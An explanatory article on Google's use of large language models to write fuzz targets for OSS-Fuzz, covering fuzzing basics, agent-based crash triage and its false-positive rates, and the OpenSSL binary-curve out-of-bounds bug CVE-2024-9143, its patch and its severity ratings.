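# Google's AI-written fuzz targets in OSS-Fuzz and the OpenSSL bug CVE-2024-9143

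## What is fuzzing, and why did Google ask language models to help with it?

Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen is an open-source system that uses large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text and code, to write fuzz targets. A fuzz target is a small program that connects an automated tester, called a fuzzer, to the code being tested. The targets run on OSS-Fuzz, a free service Google has used to test open-source software continuously since 2016. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported 26 new vulnerabilities found with targets that an LLM had written or improved. One was in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that much of the internet depends on. That bug is listed as CVE-2024-9143 in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

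### How a fuzzer finds bugs

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes and other faults. Purely random inputs do this badly, because most programs reject malformed data after a few checks, before their deeper code runs. Modern fuzzers therefore track coverage, a record of which parts of the code each input has run. The fuzzer starts with a set of sample inputs, called the corpus, and mutates them by flipping a bit, inserting or deleting a byte, or splicing two inputs together. When a mutated input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and mutates it too, so over many runs the inputs reach deeper into the program.

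A toy example in LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for a fuzzer that comes with the LLVM compiler tools, shows how tracking coverage helps. The program crashes only if its input begins with the three characters "HI!". Three random bytes would have about one chance in 16.8 million of matching. But the program checks the characters one at a time, and each correct character leads to new code, so the fuzzer can keep an input that begins with "H" and build on it. In the manual's log, coverage rises at inputs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and the crash comes soon after input 1,832.

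Crashes are easy to detect, but many memory errors do not cause one. C and C++ programs do not, by default, check that they stay inside the blocks of memory they set aside, so a program that reads two bytes past the end of a block may keep running. Before fuzzing a program, developers therefore compile into it a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory and prints a report. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) reproduced such a report for FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices. The report listed the kind of error (a read past the end of a block), the number of bytes (two), and the source file and line. OSS-Fuzz had caught the bug a few hours after the faulty change went in, and the developer fixed it within the day.

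### What a fuzz target looks like

A fuzzer produces only strings of bytes. A library offers many functions, each of which expects arguments of its own kind, and the fuzz target does the translating. Böck (2022), in *OpenSSL X.509 Email Address 4-byte Buffer Overflow (CVE-2022-3602)*, posted a complete one to a public security mailing list. Here it is with the variables renamed and the first two lines swapped:

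```c
#include <stdint.h>
#include <stddef.h>
#include "crypto/punycode.h"

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *input, size_t length) {
    unsigned int decoded[32];
    unsigned int capacity = 32;
    ossl_punycode_decode((const char *)input, length, decoded, &capacity);
    return 0;
}
```

The three `#include` lines bring in definitions, including that of the OpenSSL function under test. The name `LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput` is fixed because libFuzzer calls the function with that name once for every input, passing it the location of the bytes (`input`) and their number (`length`). The next two lines set aside room for 32 decoded characters and record that limit. The program then passes the fuzzer's bytes to the function under test, OpenSSL's decoder for punycode, which is a way of writing international characters in the plain letters that domain names allow. `return 0` ends the run, and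 the fuzzer moves on to the next input. The sanitizer checks whether the decoder stays within its memory, but nothing checks whether the decoder's answer is right.

Few targets are this short. Under LLVM's rules, a target must handle any input, including empty or huge ones, must never exit the program, must run fast, and should behave the same way each time it gets the same bytes. It must also call the function as real programs would, or the crashes will come from mistakes in the target.

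The target also limits what code the fuzzer can test. With Böck's nine-line target, a fuzzer could run for a year and test only OpenSSL's punycode decoder. The usual measure of how much code a fuzzer reaches is line coverage, the number or share of lines of source code that run during testing. A fuzzer can't find a bug in a line that never runs, but coverage is still a rough measure, because a line can run a million times without the one combination of values that breaks it.

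### OSS-Fuzz and its bottleneck

Google opened OSS-Fuzz in December 2016, more than two years after Heartbleed, an OpenSSL bug that let strangers read pieces of a server's memory. Fuzzing could easily have found that bug. The service accepts projects that have many users or are important to the world's computing infrastructure. Developers supply fuzz targets and instructions for building their project. Google's machines build it, run the fuzzers, notify the developers of any bug and later confirm the fix. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) reports that more than 99% of projects use libFuzzer, alone or with other fuzzers.

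At its launch, OSS-Fuzz was running about 4 trillion test cases a week and had found 150 bugs. By May 2025, it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to *OSS-Fuzz*, Google's own page for the project. Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseCrashReducer*, a paper from Purdue University and Google, counted 1,311 projects under test.

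In August 2023, however, Google said that OSS-Fuzz covered only around 30% of a project's code on average. Amusuo and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gao and others that traced most of the coverage gaps in OSS-Fuzz projects to the limits of their existing fuzz targets. Adding targets was the most promising remedy, but writing them was one of the few steps that nobody had automated. Each target is specific to its project, much like a unit test (a short program that checks one piece of code), and someone who knows the project, often a volunteer, has to write it.

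OpenSSL shows how such a gap can stay hidden. In October 2022 a person auditing its code reported a serious bug, CVE-2022-3602, in the punycode decoder that Böck's target calls. OpenSSL uses the decoder when it checks certificates, the signed files that websites use to prove their identity. It already had a fuzz target for certificates, but *Why CVE-2022-3602 was not detected by fuzz testing* (2022), a blog post, reported that this target read certificates and never verified them. The source file that does the verifying had zero coverage. Another OpenSSL target did enter the verification code but exited early, because random bytes do not form a valid chain of signed certificates. The blogger modified the certificate target to get past that obstacle, but the check on names, which contained the bug, needed a further well-formed certificate. Anyone who saw only the list of targets could have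 assumed that fuzzing covered certificate checks.

### The August 2023 experiment

Writing fuzz targets looks like a good job for an LLM because the programs are short, they resemble the unit tests common in public code, and a compiler immediately rejects many of the bad ones. The LLM writes only the few lines that pass the fuzzer's inputs to the code being tested. The fuzzer generates those inputs and, together with the sanitizer, finds the bugs.

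Google built a framework that ran the whole sequence automatically. A tool called Fuzz Introspector picked out a part of a project's code that seemed promising and that existing targets tested too little. The framework put that code and other information about the project into a prompt and asked the LLM for a fuzz target. If the target failed to compile, the framework sent the compiler's errors back to the LLM and asked for a corrected version. Once a target ran, the framework measured whether coverage had changed. The prompts, which Google's 2024 account describes as fixed examples plus the compilation errors, were simple by later standards.

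At first, the LLM's code would not compile. After Google rewrote the prompts several times, code coverage in sample projects rose by between 1.5% and 31%. The best-documented case is tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, where line coverage rose from 38% to 69% with no help from Google's staff. That gain of 31 percentage points matches the top of the range, so the 31% figure probably comes from this one library.

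Google estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to match the tinyxml2 result, and that covering every OSS-Fuzz project by hand would take several years. That fits a simple calculation, since a thousand projects at a day each come to about four working years. If anything, the estimate is too low, because a library the size of OpenSSL would take more than a day.

These results, though, measure how much code the fuzzer reached, and they come from a sample of projects. When Google later tried many more projects, it found what it called a "long tail" for which the LLM could not produce a single working target. The 2023 announcement included no new vulnerabilities, only one that was already known.

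### An old bug found again

For OpenSSL, the LLM wrote a working fuzz target that rediscovered CVE-2022-3602. OpenSSL (2022) explained in its advisory that an attacker could craft an email address in a certificate so that OpenSSL wrote four bytes of the attacker's choosing past the end of a block of memory. Such an error can crash a program and may let an attacker run code on the machine. OpenSSL first rated the bug critical, then lowered the rating to high. One reason, according to OpenSSL's *CVE-2022-3786 and CVE-2022-3602* (2022), was that on some versions of Linux the four bytes landed in memory not yet in use, and nothing crashed. On those systems, a fuzzer without a sanitizer could have triggered the bug without detecting it.

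Google concluded that covering more code should uncover more bugs, since this bug, though not new, lay in code that fuzzing had not previously covered. That modest conclusion is reasonable, but finding a known bug is much weaker evidence than finding an unknown one.

For one thing, fuzz targets for the decoder had been online for nine months when Google made its announcement. Böck posted his on 2 November 2022, the day after OpenSSL published the fix, and reported that it crashed the decoder "almost instantly". Valsorda, in *Why Did the OpenSSL Punycode Vulnerability Happen*, reprinted it to show how little it took. Nine days after Böck's message, Pauli (2022), in *punycode*, added a punycode target to OpenSSL's source code. The training data of an LLM trained on public code and text could have included any of these targets, so a successful run doesn't show whether the model worked out how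 to call the decoder or reproduced a solution from its training data.

Hindsight also makes the search easier. OpenSSL had fixed the bug in version 3.0.7, so the experiment had to use older code that still contained it. An experimenter looking for a known bug can tell when to stop and can match the crash against a published description. A crash from an unknown bug has no such description, so someone has to work out whether the fault lies in the library or in the fuzz target. With LLM-written targets, this turned out to be a large part of the work. Maier (2022), a subscriber to the mailing list, had made a similar complaint about Böck's own demonstration in *OpenSSL X.509 Email Address 4-byte Buffer Overflow (CVE-2022-3602)*, calling it "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

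However, the bug was easy to find, which supports Google's diagnosis of the bottleneck. Valsorda considered the decoder an ideal candidate for fuzzing with existing tools because it was new C code that parsed untrusted data, but nobody had written the nine lines in time. If people lack time and attention more than skill, a machine that writes mediocre targets for thousands of functions with little human effort could be useful, even if it never writes one that an expert could not. To show this, Google needed to find unknown bugs in projects that people had already fuzzed for years.

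The first of those came within half a year. The main events ran as follows:

- 16 August 2023: Google announces the experiment, with the tinyxml2 result and the rediscovered OpenSSL bug.
- January 2024: Google releases the framework as open source, after trying it on more than 300 projects in C and C++. It also reports two previously unknown vulnerabilities, in cJSON and libplist, two widely used libraries that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years.
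- 20 November 2024: Google reports the 26 new vulnerabilities, CVE-2024-9143 among them, from a version of the system that also runs the targets and analyses the crashes.

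## How does the system write a fuzz target and decide whether a crash is real?

In November 2024 Google divided the work of writing and using a fuzz target into five steps:

1. Draft the target.
2. Fix the errors that stop it from compiling.
3. Run it briefly and fix any mistakes that make it crash at once.
4. Run it for longer and triage any crashes, which means working out what caused each one and whether it is a real bug in the project.
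5. Patch the bug.

The August 2023 experiment automated the first two steps. By November 2024 the system could do the first four, but people still had to review the crashes, and Google had no patching results to share.

### What the LLM gets and returns

Google illustrates the first step with `buffer_append_base64_decode`, a function that decodes base64 (a way of writing binary data as plain text) and adds the result to a buffer. The prompt contains the function's signature, which lists the types of its arguments, its source code, and the code of other functions that call it. It also includes instructions that the target must compile and call the function. The fuzzer can supply the text to decode, but the target must first create a valid buffer, and the code of the calling functions shows how to do this.

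The 2023 prompts contained much less, and LLMs tend to make up project details they aren't given. Google therefore built an index of the projects in OSS-Fuzz so it could automatically add type definitions, cross-references and existing unit tests to each prompt.

The second step catches many of the remaining inventions. In Google's example, a target for a web library uses a type called `MultiPartFile`, which the library does not contain. The compiler reports the missing type, and the LLM corrects the code.

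A target that compiles can still use the library wrongly, so the system next runs it briefly. If it crashes immediately, the bug is probably in the target. One of Google's targets used `sqlite3_blob_open` to open a value in a table of the database engine SQLite, but it had never created the table. It crashed with a null-pointer access, an attempt to use an address that points to nothing. The LLM added a command to create the table before the call. The fuzzer still supplied the table and column names, so the repaired target could keep testing strange names.

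Crashes in the fourth step are harder to judge. The LLM receives the crash report, the fuzz target and the relevant project code. It must first choose whether the bug is in the target or the project, and then give a short analysis. Google's example is a crash in snappy, a compression library. The sanitizer reported that snappy's compression code had read freed memory, but the LLM correctly identified the target as the cause. The target had cut the fuzzer's input into chunks and passed snappy their addresses, then freed the chunks before snappy read them.

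Google's post did not report how often the LLM is right, and one correct answer is not enough to tell. Google said it wanted triage good enough to need no human review, and that its results probably contained more vulnerabilities than the 26 it had reported. That suggests the count depended partly on how many crashes people had time to check.

For the fifth step, Google had only earlier work on bugs in general. According to Google's *Scaling security with AI* (2024), a separate system that wrote and tested patches had resolved 15% of the bugs it was given. People reviewed the best candidate patch for each bug.

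### From fixed prompts to agents

With fixed prompts, Google had to guess in advance what the LLM would need to know. Its 2024 plans therefore included a move to agents, which are LLMs that can call tools, read the results and choose what to do next. Amusuo and colleagues described the resulting design in October 2025. It has four agents:

| Agent | Job | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Prototyper | Writes the first fuzz target | Compiler, code search |
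| Enhancer | Revises the target after each run | Compiler, code search |
| Coverage analyser | Suggests ways to reach more code | Code search |
| Crash analyser | Classifies each crash as an error in the project or in the target | Code search, debugger |

The prototyper writes a target, the system runs it, the two analysers study the results, and the enhancer uses their advice to revise the target. The cycle ends when the system classifies a crash as a real bug, when coverage stops rising, or after a set number of rounds. The crash analyser can use the debugger to inspect the values in memory at the moment of the crash, whereas the 2024 triage prompt included only the report and the source code.

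The agents came too late to explain the 2024 results. A 2025 copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 30 bugs found with generated targets. The default prompt accounts for 27 of them, including the OpenSSL bug. Another two came from a prompt labelled "test-to-harness", which apparently turns an existing unit test into a fuzz target, and one came from the agents.

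### Why so many crashes are false

Many of the barely tested functions that OSS-Fuzz-Gen looks for are internal functions, reached through public functions that already have targets. A target that calls an internal function directly, as Böck's punycode target did, avoids whatever blocks the fuzzer from reaching it through the public ones. But it also skips any checks that the rest of the program makes before calling the function.

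Amusuo and colleagues illustrate this with `crxDecodePlane`, a function in LibRaw, a library that reads raw photographs from digital cameras. Here is the core of an LLM-written target for it, shortened and with the variables renamed:

```cpp
FuzzedDataProvider fuzz(input, length);
uint32_t plane = fuzz.ConsumeIntegralInRange<uint32_t>(0, 3);
size_t n = fuzz.ConsumeIntegralInRange<size_t>(0, 2048);
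std::vector<uint8_t> bytes = fuzz.ConsumeBytes<uint8_t>(n);
processor.crxDecodePlane(bytes.data(), plane);
```

The first line sets up a helper that divides the fuzzer's input into separate values. The target then takes a plane number from 0 to 3, a size of up to 2,048, and that many bytes, and passes the bytes to `crxDecodePlane`. That function needs a finished `CrxImage`, a structure that holds the number of rows and columns in the image and the address of its tiles, but it doesn't check what it receives. If the block of bytes is too small, the function reads past the end. If the block is large enough, the function treats some of the random bytes as an address and tries to read from it. Either can crash the program, but no photograph could cause the same crash if every real caller passes a properly built image.

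False positives are common. Between July and September 2025, Amusuo and colleagues ran the system on 1,555 functions from 336 OSS-Fuzz projects, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They allowed ten attempts per function, with up to five rounds of revision per attempt and five minutes of fuzzing per target. The run produced 4,835 crashes, about three per function, and the system marked 70% of them as false positives. The 70% figure relies on the system's own labels, because nobody checked all the crashes by hand.

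### Two ways to reduce false crashes

The first remedy is meant to prevent false crashes. Before the prototyper starts, a new agent reads the function and the code that calls it, then writes the rules for calling it correctly. The rules cover how to build the inputs, what values they may take, how they relate to one another (a pointer and its length, for example), and what must run before and after the call. For `crxDecodePlane`, the rules included passing a valid `CrxImage`, calling a particular setup function first, and keeping the plane number below the number of planes in the image.

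These rules improved the targets, raising the share that followed every rule from 38.9% to 63.1%, as judged by Gemini, whose judgements the researchers checked by hand for five functions. The total number of crashes fell by only 4.8%, from 5,080 to 4,835. Amusuo and colleagues' table gives a total drop of 15.0%, but that is the sum of the percentage drops in their three groups of functions (2.6%, 8.1% and 4.3%). The rules also did little to separate real bugs from false ones, because the share marked false was about 70% with or without them.

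To find out why, the researchers studied 20 of the remaining crashes. Twelve happened in other functions that the target called, and four happened deeper in the code than the agent had looked. Three came from incomplete rules. In the last case, the coverage analyser had recommended a change that broke one of the rules.

The second remedy filters crashes after they happen. A validation agent traces each crash that the crash analyser has attributed to the project back through the calling code to see whether normal use of the program could cause it. In one example, a target passed a single byte to `flexbuffers::GetRoot`, which reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that there are two. The agent found that the project's own program, `flatc`, first rejects anything shorter than three bytes, so it classified the crash as impossible in normal use, although the function does contain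 a bug.

This filter removed far more crashes. Amusuo and colleagues report a reduction of 57.3–61.3% in their summary, but their detailed results show 57.3%, 65.2% and 61.2% for the three groups, or 1,696 of 2,785 crashes overall. These percentages cover only crashes that the crash analyser had already blamed on the project. If the filter's verdicts were correct, and the same rate applied to the 30% of crashes that the system had not marked false, about 88% of the 4,835 crashes would be false.

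But the verdicts were often poorly supported. When the researchers reviewed 20 of the agent's analyses by hand, they found only ten reliable, four of which concerned real bugs. In most of the others, the agent had misidentified where the crash happened or what caused it, often because the crash analyser had described the crash poorly. An unreliable analysis can still reach the right verdict, so this does not mean that half the verdicts were wrong. But because the review covered only 20 analyses and nobody fully checked the rejected crashes, the number of real bugs the filter rejected is unknown.

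The agent's verdicts also call for caution because they sometimes changed between runs. The researchers ran it three times on each of 200 crashes, and it gave the same verdict every time for 137 of them, or 68%. Nearly all of those verdicts were "false", and only six crashes were consistently classified as real. Amusuo and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign of accuracy, but an agent that rejected every crash would be perfectly consistent and would identify no real ones. Removing the step-by-step guidance from the prompt also changed the results in 60% of cases.

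Some of the disagreements were about what should count as a bug. The agent once judged a crash to be real because three public functions could trigger it, and another time judged the same crash not to be real because the project itself always used those functions correctly. Other programs that call a library's public functions may use them incorrectly, so a filter that considers only the project's own code can reject a bug that affects those programs.

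### What a target costs

Amusuo and colleagues put the LLM cost, with both new agents included, at $0.94 for one attempt at a target. About three-quarters of that came from using tools such as code search. At ten attempts per function, the cost was about $9.40 per function, $43.50 per project and $14,616 for all 336 projects. These figures exclude the cost of Google's computers and the time people spend checking crashes.

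That last omission matters most. The paper's comparison with human work uses an assumed wage of about $70 an hour for a junior Google engineer. At that rate, an hour spent on one doubtful crash costs as much as generating 74 targets, so triage now probably accounts for most of the cost of finding a bug this way.

### False crashes in other systems

OSS-Fuzz-Gen isn't the only generator with this problem. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzAgent*, tested their own system and several others on 20 C and C++ libraries, and checked by hand the crashes that four of the systems had classified as library bugs:

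| System | Crashes classified as library bugs | Real bugs | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94.4% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.7% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99.1% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20.3% |

These rates can't be compared with the 70% for OSS-Fuzz-Gen, which is the share of all crashes that the system itself marked false. The table covers only crashes that passed each system's own filter, with duplicates removed, and people made the final judgement. Lyu and colleagues give no such rate for OSS-Fuzz-Gen, which found no bugs in their test.

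Much of FuzzAgent's advantage seems to come from the evidence it collects. PromeFuzz wrongly attributed one crash to libaom, a video library. The fuzz target had caused the crash by choosing between two image formats but always allocating memory for the smaller one. The program crashed deep inside the encoder, and neither the list of function calls nor the documentation PromeFuzz had retrieved revealed the mismatch. FuzzAgent reruns a crash in a debugger, reads the values (here, the chosen format and the sizes of the memory blocks), and looks up the rules that apply to them.

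FuzzAgent's own developers made the comparison, but library maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102 bugs. The researchers had eliminated 20 of the 26 false positives themselves, but when they repeated the analysis of those 20 with the newer GLM-5.2 instead of DeepSeek V3.2, it classified 14 correctly.

The researchers dropped the other six, which had passed their own review, only after hearing from maintainers. Three involved behaviour that the maintainers considered normal but had never documented. In one, a video library ran out of memory on an enormous image, and the maintainers replied that the format allows images of up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels. Even a stronger LLM could not look up such undocumented rules. Lyu and colleagues still check every bug by hand before reporting it.

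### What became of Google's 2024 plans

Google has made the most visible progress on patches. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, November 2024), which has three Google co-authors, describes an agent tested on 588 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found. The agent's patches stopped the crash in 52.4% of cases. With newer LLMs, the figure rose to between 61% and 72% in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS-Fuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agent also stopped the crash for 33 of 45 bugs that nobody had yet fixed, and developers had accepted five of its patches by the time of the paper. Stopping the crash is a weak test on its own, because a patch that removed the feature containing the bug would also pass.

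Google's patching agent, CodeMender, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, according to Google DeepMind (2025). In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz would attach CodeMender's patches to its reports of memory errors in C and C++ projects. Enrolled projects receive the patches unless they opt out. The system first checks that a patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. During the beta, Google engineers also review each patch, a step they describe as temporary.

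Patching is therefore part of OSS-Fuzz, but Kilian and Ingram do not describe automatic target-writing as a standard feature. They say that Google demonstrated it in 2023 and that maintainers still have to look after their fuzz targets. Google had also hoped that researchers would use OSS-Fuzz to test their own AI bug-finders, and some have. *OSS-CRS* (2026), for example, reports ten previously unknown bugs in eight OSS-Fuzz projects, found with a system that had won an automated bug-finding competition.

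There is much less evidence that crashes are triaged without human review. Kilian and Ingram say OSS-Fuzz has a near-zero false positive rate, but that rate is for the whole service, and they don't give a separate one for LLM-written targets. They also don't mention reporting crashes from those targets without a person checking them first.

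## What was the OpenSSL bug, and how dangerous was it?

CVE-2024-9143 is an out-of-bounds access bug in OpenSSL's arithmetic for binary curves, a little-used kind of elliptic curve. A certain kind of invalid input makes the code read and write memory outside the block OpenSSL set aside. In the worst case an attacker might run code on the machine, but OpenSSL's developers knew of no protocol that would pass such input to the faulty code.

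### The arithmetic of binary curves

Elliptic curves underlie much of public-key cryptography. A binary elliptic curve is the set of solutions to y² + xy = x³ + ax² + b, where a and b are fixed for each curve. Here x, y, a and b are all polynomials whose coefficients are 0 or 1, such as t³ + t + 1. When a program adds two of these polynomials, matching terms cancel, so (t³ + t) + (t + 1) = t³ + 1.

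Multiplication makes the polynomials longer, so the program shortens them in a step called reduction. Each curve comes with a field polynomial, which the program treats as equal to zero. If the field polynomial is t⁸ + t⁴ + t³ + t + 1, the program can replace t⁸ with t⁴ + t³ + t + 1 wherever it appears, and no result needs a power above t⁷.

A field polynomial must be irreducible, meaning that, like a prime number, it has no smaller factors. It needs a constant term (the final 1), because without one it would be divisible by t.

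OpenSSL first stores the field polynomial as a bitmask, a number with one binary digit for each power of t. The function `BN_GF2m_poly2arr` then converts the bitmask into a list of exponents and marks the end of the list with −1. Here are a valid polynomial and an invalid one (0x marks a number in base 16):

| Field polynomial | Bitmask | In binary | List of exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| t⁸ + t⁴ + t³ + t + 1 (valid) | 0x11b | 1 0001 1011 | [8, 4, 3, 1, 0, −1] |
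| t⁷ + t⁶ + t⁵ + t⁴ + t (invalid) | 0xf2 | 1111 0010 | [7, 6, 5, 4, 1, −1] |

The invalid polynomial has no constant term, so its list has no 0.

### How the loop runs off the end of the list

The function `BN_GF2m_mod_arr` performs the reduction. This is the core of its last stage in OpenSSL's code before the fix, shortened, with the variables renamed and the word size set to 64 bits:

```c
for (k = 1; exponents[k] != 0; k++) {
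    word  = exponents[k] / 64;
    shift = exponents[k] % 64;
    value[word] ^= overflow << shift;
}
```

`value` is the polynomial being reduced, stored in 64-bit words, and `overflow` holds the terms whose degree is too high. For each exponent in the list, the loop computes which word to change and how far to shift the overflow, then XORs the shifted overflow into that word (`^=`), which adds the polynomials. It skips the first exponent, which belongs to the term being replaced, and another line handles the constant term.

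With 0x11b the loop processes 4, 3 and 1, reaches the 0 and stops. With 0xf2 it processes 6, 5, 4 and 1, then treats the −1 as another exponent, because it checks only for 0. The list has room for six entries, so the loop next reads a seventh from the memory just past the list. If that entry were 1,000,000, the loop would change word 15,625 of `value`, about 125,000 bytes past the start of a polynomial that should fit in one word. It would continue until it found a 0 or the program crashed.

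OpenSSL's code for setting up a curve first checked only that the polynomial had three or five terms, the only forms it supports. It counted them by taking the length of the list and subtracting one for the end marker. For 0xf2 that gives 6 − 1 = 5, so the polynomial passed.

Even then, the loop runs only if the value needs reducing, which for 0xf2 means it contains t⁷ or a higher power. A program could set up a curve with a = b = 1 and this bad polynomial without a memory error, and fail only in a later calculation.

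### The fix

Google reported the bug on 16 September 2024. The patch by the OpenSSL developer Viktor Dukhovni is dated 19 September, and OpenSSL published it with a security advisory on 16 October.

A bitmask is odd exactly when the polynomial has a constant term. The conversion function now reports failure for every even number, not only for zero as before (Dukhovni, 2024, *Harden BN_GF2m_poly2arr against misuse*). The patch did not change the reduction loop. The check on the number of terms is also unchanged, as Debian's *ec2_smpl.c* for version 3.6.1 shows, but it now rejects 0xf2 because the conversion fails.

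Dukhovni also fixed a miscount. The bitmask 0xf3 has six terms, which filled the list and left no room for the −1. The function still returned 6, as it would for five terms and the −1, so a polynomial with too many terms passed the check. Its list contained a 0, so the reduction loop would have stopped in time, but code that looks for the −1 could have run past the end. The patch also limits the degree (the highest exponent), so an attacker can't tie up the processor with an enormous polynomial. OpenSSL's new regression test, which checks that old bugs haven't returned, tries 0xf2, 0xf3 and a polynomial whose degree is too high.

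### Why certificates cannot trigger it

The punycode bug of 2022 was serious because an attacker could put the harmful input in a certificate. An attacker can't do that with CVE-2024-9143. Most certificates only name a standard curve, whose field polynomial is already in OpenSSL. A certificate can define its own curve, but it must use the X9.62 format, which lists the polynomial's degree and middle exponents and assumes a constant term of 1. For 0x11b, the certificate would contain 8 and the exponents 1, 3 and 4, and the decoder would add the constant term. A certificate therefore can't encode 0xf2, which has no constant term.

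An internet standard forbids certificates that define their own curves, but Dukhovni noted that OpenSSL enforces the ban only after decoding the certificate. If the X9.62 format could express an even polynomial, the ban would therefore come too late to prevent the bug from being triggered.

A vulnerable program would therefore have to accept binary curves from untrusted sources in some other format and pass the polynomial directly to a function such as `EC_GROUP_new_curve_GF2m`. OpenSSL's *Low-level invalid GF(2^m) parameters lead to OOB memory access (CVE-2024-9143)* (2024) called such a format "exotic". The function is public, so such a program could exist, but OpenSSL considered it unlikely.

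Because OpenSSL's own certificate code never passes an even polynomial, a crash filter like the one Amusuo and colleagues tested could have dismissed this crash as a false positive. The documentation might even have supported dismissing it. OpenBSD's manual page *BN_GF2m_add*, which covers the same functions in another version of the library, makes the user responsible for supplying an irreducible polynomial. But it warns that a bad one will typically produce "nonsensical results", which is much milder than corrupted memory.

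### Why OpenSSL did not rule out code execution

OpenSSL warned in its advisory that remote code execution "cannot easily be ruled out". This is a risk because the loop writes to memory as well as reading it. The bits it writes come from the value being reduced, which may be a curve coefficient that the attacker supplied, and where it writes them depends on the contents of memory after the list. An attacker who could influence those contents might be able to alter an address that the program later uses to decide what code to run.

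That would take considerable luck or skill, but it would also be hard to prove impossible. The curve setup stores the list in the curve's record, while another function, `BN_GF2m_mod`, stores it temporarily on the stack. The data that follows the list in memory differs between the two, and in the second case it also depends on the compiler and the calling program.

### How severe was it?

OpenSSL rated the bug "Low", its lowest severity level, and did not issue new releases for it. Instead, it added the fix to the public source code, to be included in the next scheduled version of each branch.

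Others scored the bug under CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-9143* (2024), an entry in a vulnerability database run from Luxembourg, attributes the 4.3 that appears in many listings to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-9143* gives 3.7, and SUSE, another Linux company, gave the bug 7.0.

| Organisation | Rating | Difficulty of attack | Expected harm |
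|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Low | Few or no vulnerable programs | Crash, possibly code execution |
| Red Hat | 3.7 | High | Limited loss of service |
| CISA | 4.3 (medium) | Low, but the attacker needs some access | Limited tampering with data |
| SUSE | 7.0 (moderate) | High | Serious loss of service, limited leaks and tampering |

The scores are based on different assumptions about what the bug does. CISA scored it as having no effect on availability, although a crash is the most obvious result. SUSE's score is at the bottom of the CVSS range for "high" severity, but the company called the bug "moderate".

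Kunz (2024), in *Re: CVE-2024-9143*, asked on a public security mailing list why OpenSSL and SUSE had rated the bug so differently, and both replied privately. Kunz reported that OpenSSL takes the likelihood of exploitation into account and considered it extremely low. SUSE had used the plain CVSS formula, which accounts for how difficult an attack is but not for the possibility that hardly any vulnerable programs exist. OpenSSL's rating is more useful for deciding how urgently to update a server, because the rarity of vulnerable programs is the most important fact about this bug.

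None of the four called the bug critical. Google's announcement used that word for OpenSSL itself, though a hasty reader could easily think it described the bug. One social media post collected by the security company Intruder called the bug "severe".

Many systems did not contain the faulty code. Red Hat had never enabled binary curves in its Linux distribution. OpenBSD, an operating system with its own version of the library, had also removed the code. Its log shows that the developers deleted the whole file, *bn_gf2m.c*, in April 2023, more than a year before Google's report. But the CIRCL record lists several Siemens industrial products as affected. These products include a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, though an attacker can't necessarily reach the bug in them.

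CISA recorded no exploitation on the day of the advisory. The same record includes a forecast from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. On 30 September 2026, its estimate for this bug was 5.8%, higher than for about 93% of vulnerabilities. But EPSS doesn't analyze the code itself, and OpenSSL's popularity may account for much of the estimate. The advisory gives a specific reason why ordinary programs are safe, which deserves more weight than the EPSS forecast.

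### Was the bug two decades old?

Google wrote that the vulnerability had "likely been present for two decades". The bug is probably younger, although the code for binary curves, which has a copyright notice from 2002, and the loop that stops only at 0 are both that old.

Apple hosts a copy of the code from OpenSSL 0.9.8, a series that began in 2005. It has the same loop, but stopping at 0 was correct then because the lists had no −1, and 0 was both the exponent of the constant term and the end marker. The conversion function in that copy rejects any polynomial without a constant term. The curve setup in an old copy of OpenSSL's *ec2_smpl.c* would also have rejected a polynomial that failed this conversion.

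OpenSSL's developers later changed the format so that −1 marks the end of the list. A code comparison from Chromium, the open-source browser project, shows the list changing from a type that can't hold negative numbers to one that can, and gaining an extra slot. The conversion function no longer needed a constant term to finish its list, and the newer code accepts polynomials that lack one. But the reduction loop still relied on finding a 0.

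OpenBSD was still importing 0.9.8 code in January 2009, and the new format seems to have arrived with OpenSSL 1.0.0 in 2010. That would make the bug about 14 years old when Google reported it. Google qualified its own estimate with "as far as we can tell". Even 14 years is a long time for a bug to survive in such a closely watched library.

### Could existing fuzz targets have found it?

Google also claimed that the existing human-written fuzz targets could not have found the bug. This is right for any target that feeds certificates or encoded keys to OpenSSL, because the X9.62 encoding cannot express the bad polynomial.

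An earlier bug in the same file, CVE-2015-1788, is an infinite loop in `BN_GF2m_mod_inv`, the function that finds inverses on binary curves. The function finishes only if the field polynomial is irreducible, and the X9.62 format doesn't guarantee that. For example, the format can express t⁸ + t⁴ + 1, which has a constant term but is reducible because it equals (t² + t + 1)⁴.

The finder's account, *CVE-2015-1788* (2015), describes a short program that read an encoded curve from a file and passed it to OpenSSL's decoder. The finder ran this program under the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop, starting with a few sample curves, and a full cycle took 22 hours. The bug found this way could only hang a program, but it was more dangerous in practice than CVE-2024-9143 because an attacker could trigger it with a certificate. It affected web clients, servers that ask clients for certificates, and software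 that issues certificates.

In 2015 a person fuzzed binary curves with unusual field polynomials, but every polynomial went through the decoder, which always supplied a constant term. To find the 2024 bug, a fuzz target had to skip the decoder and pass a polynomial directly to the lower-level functions, as the LLM-written one evidently did.

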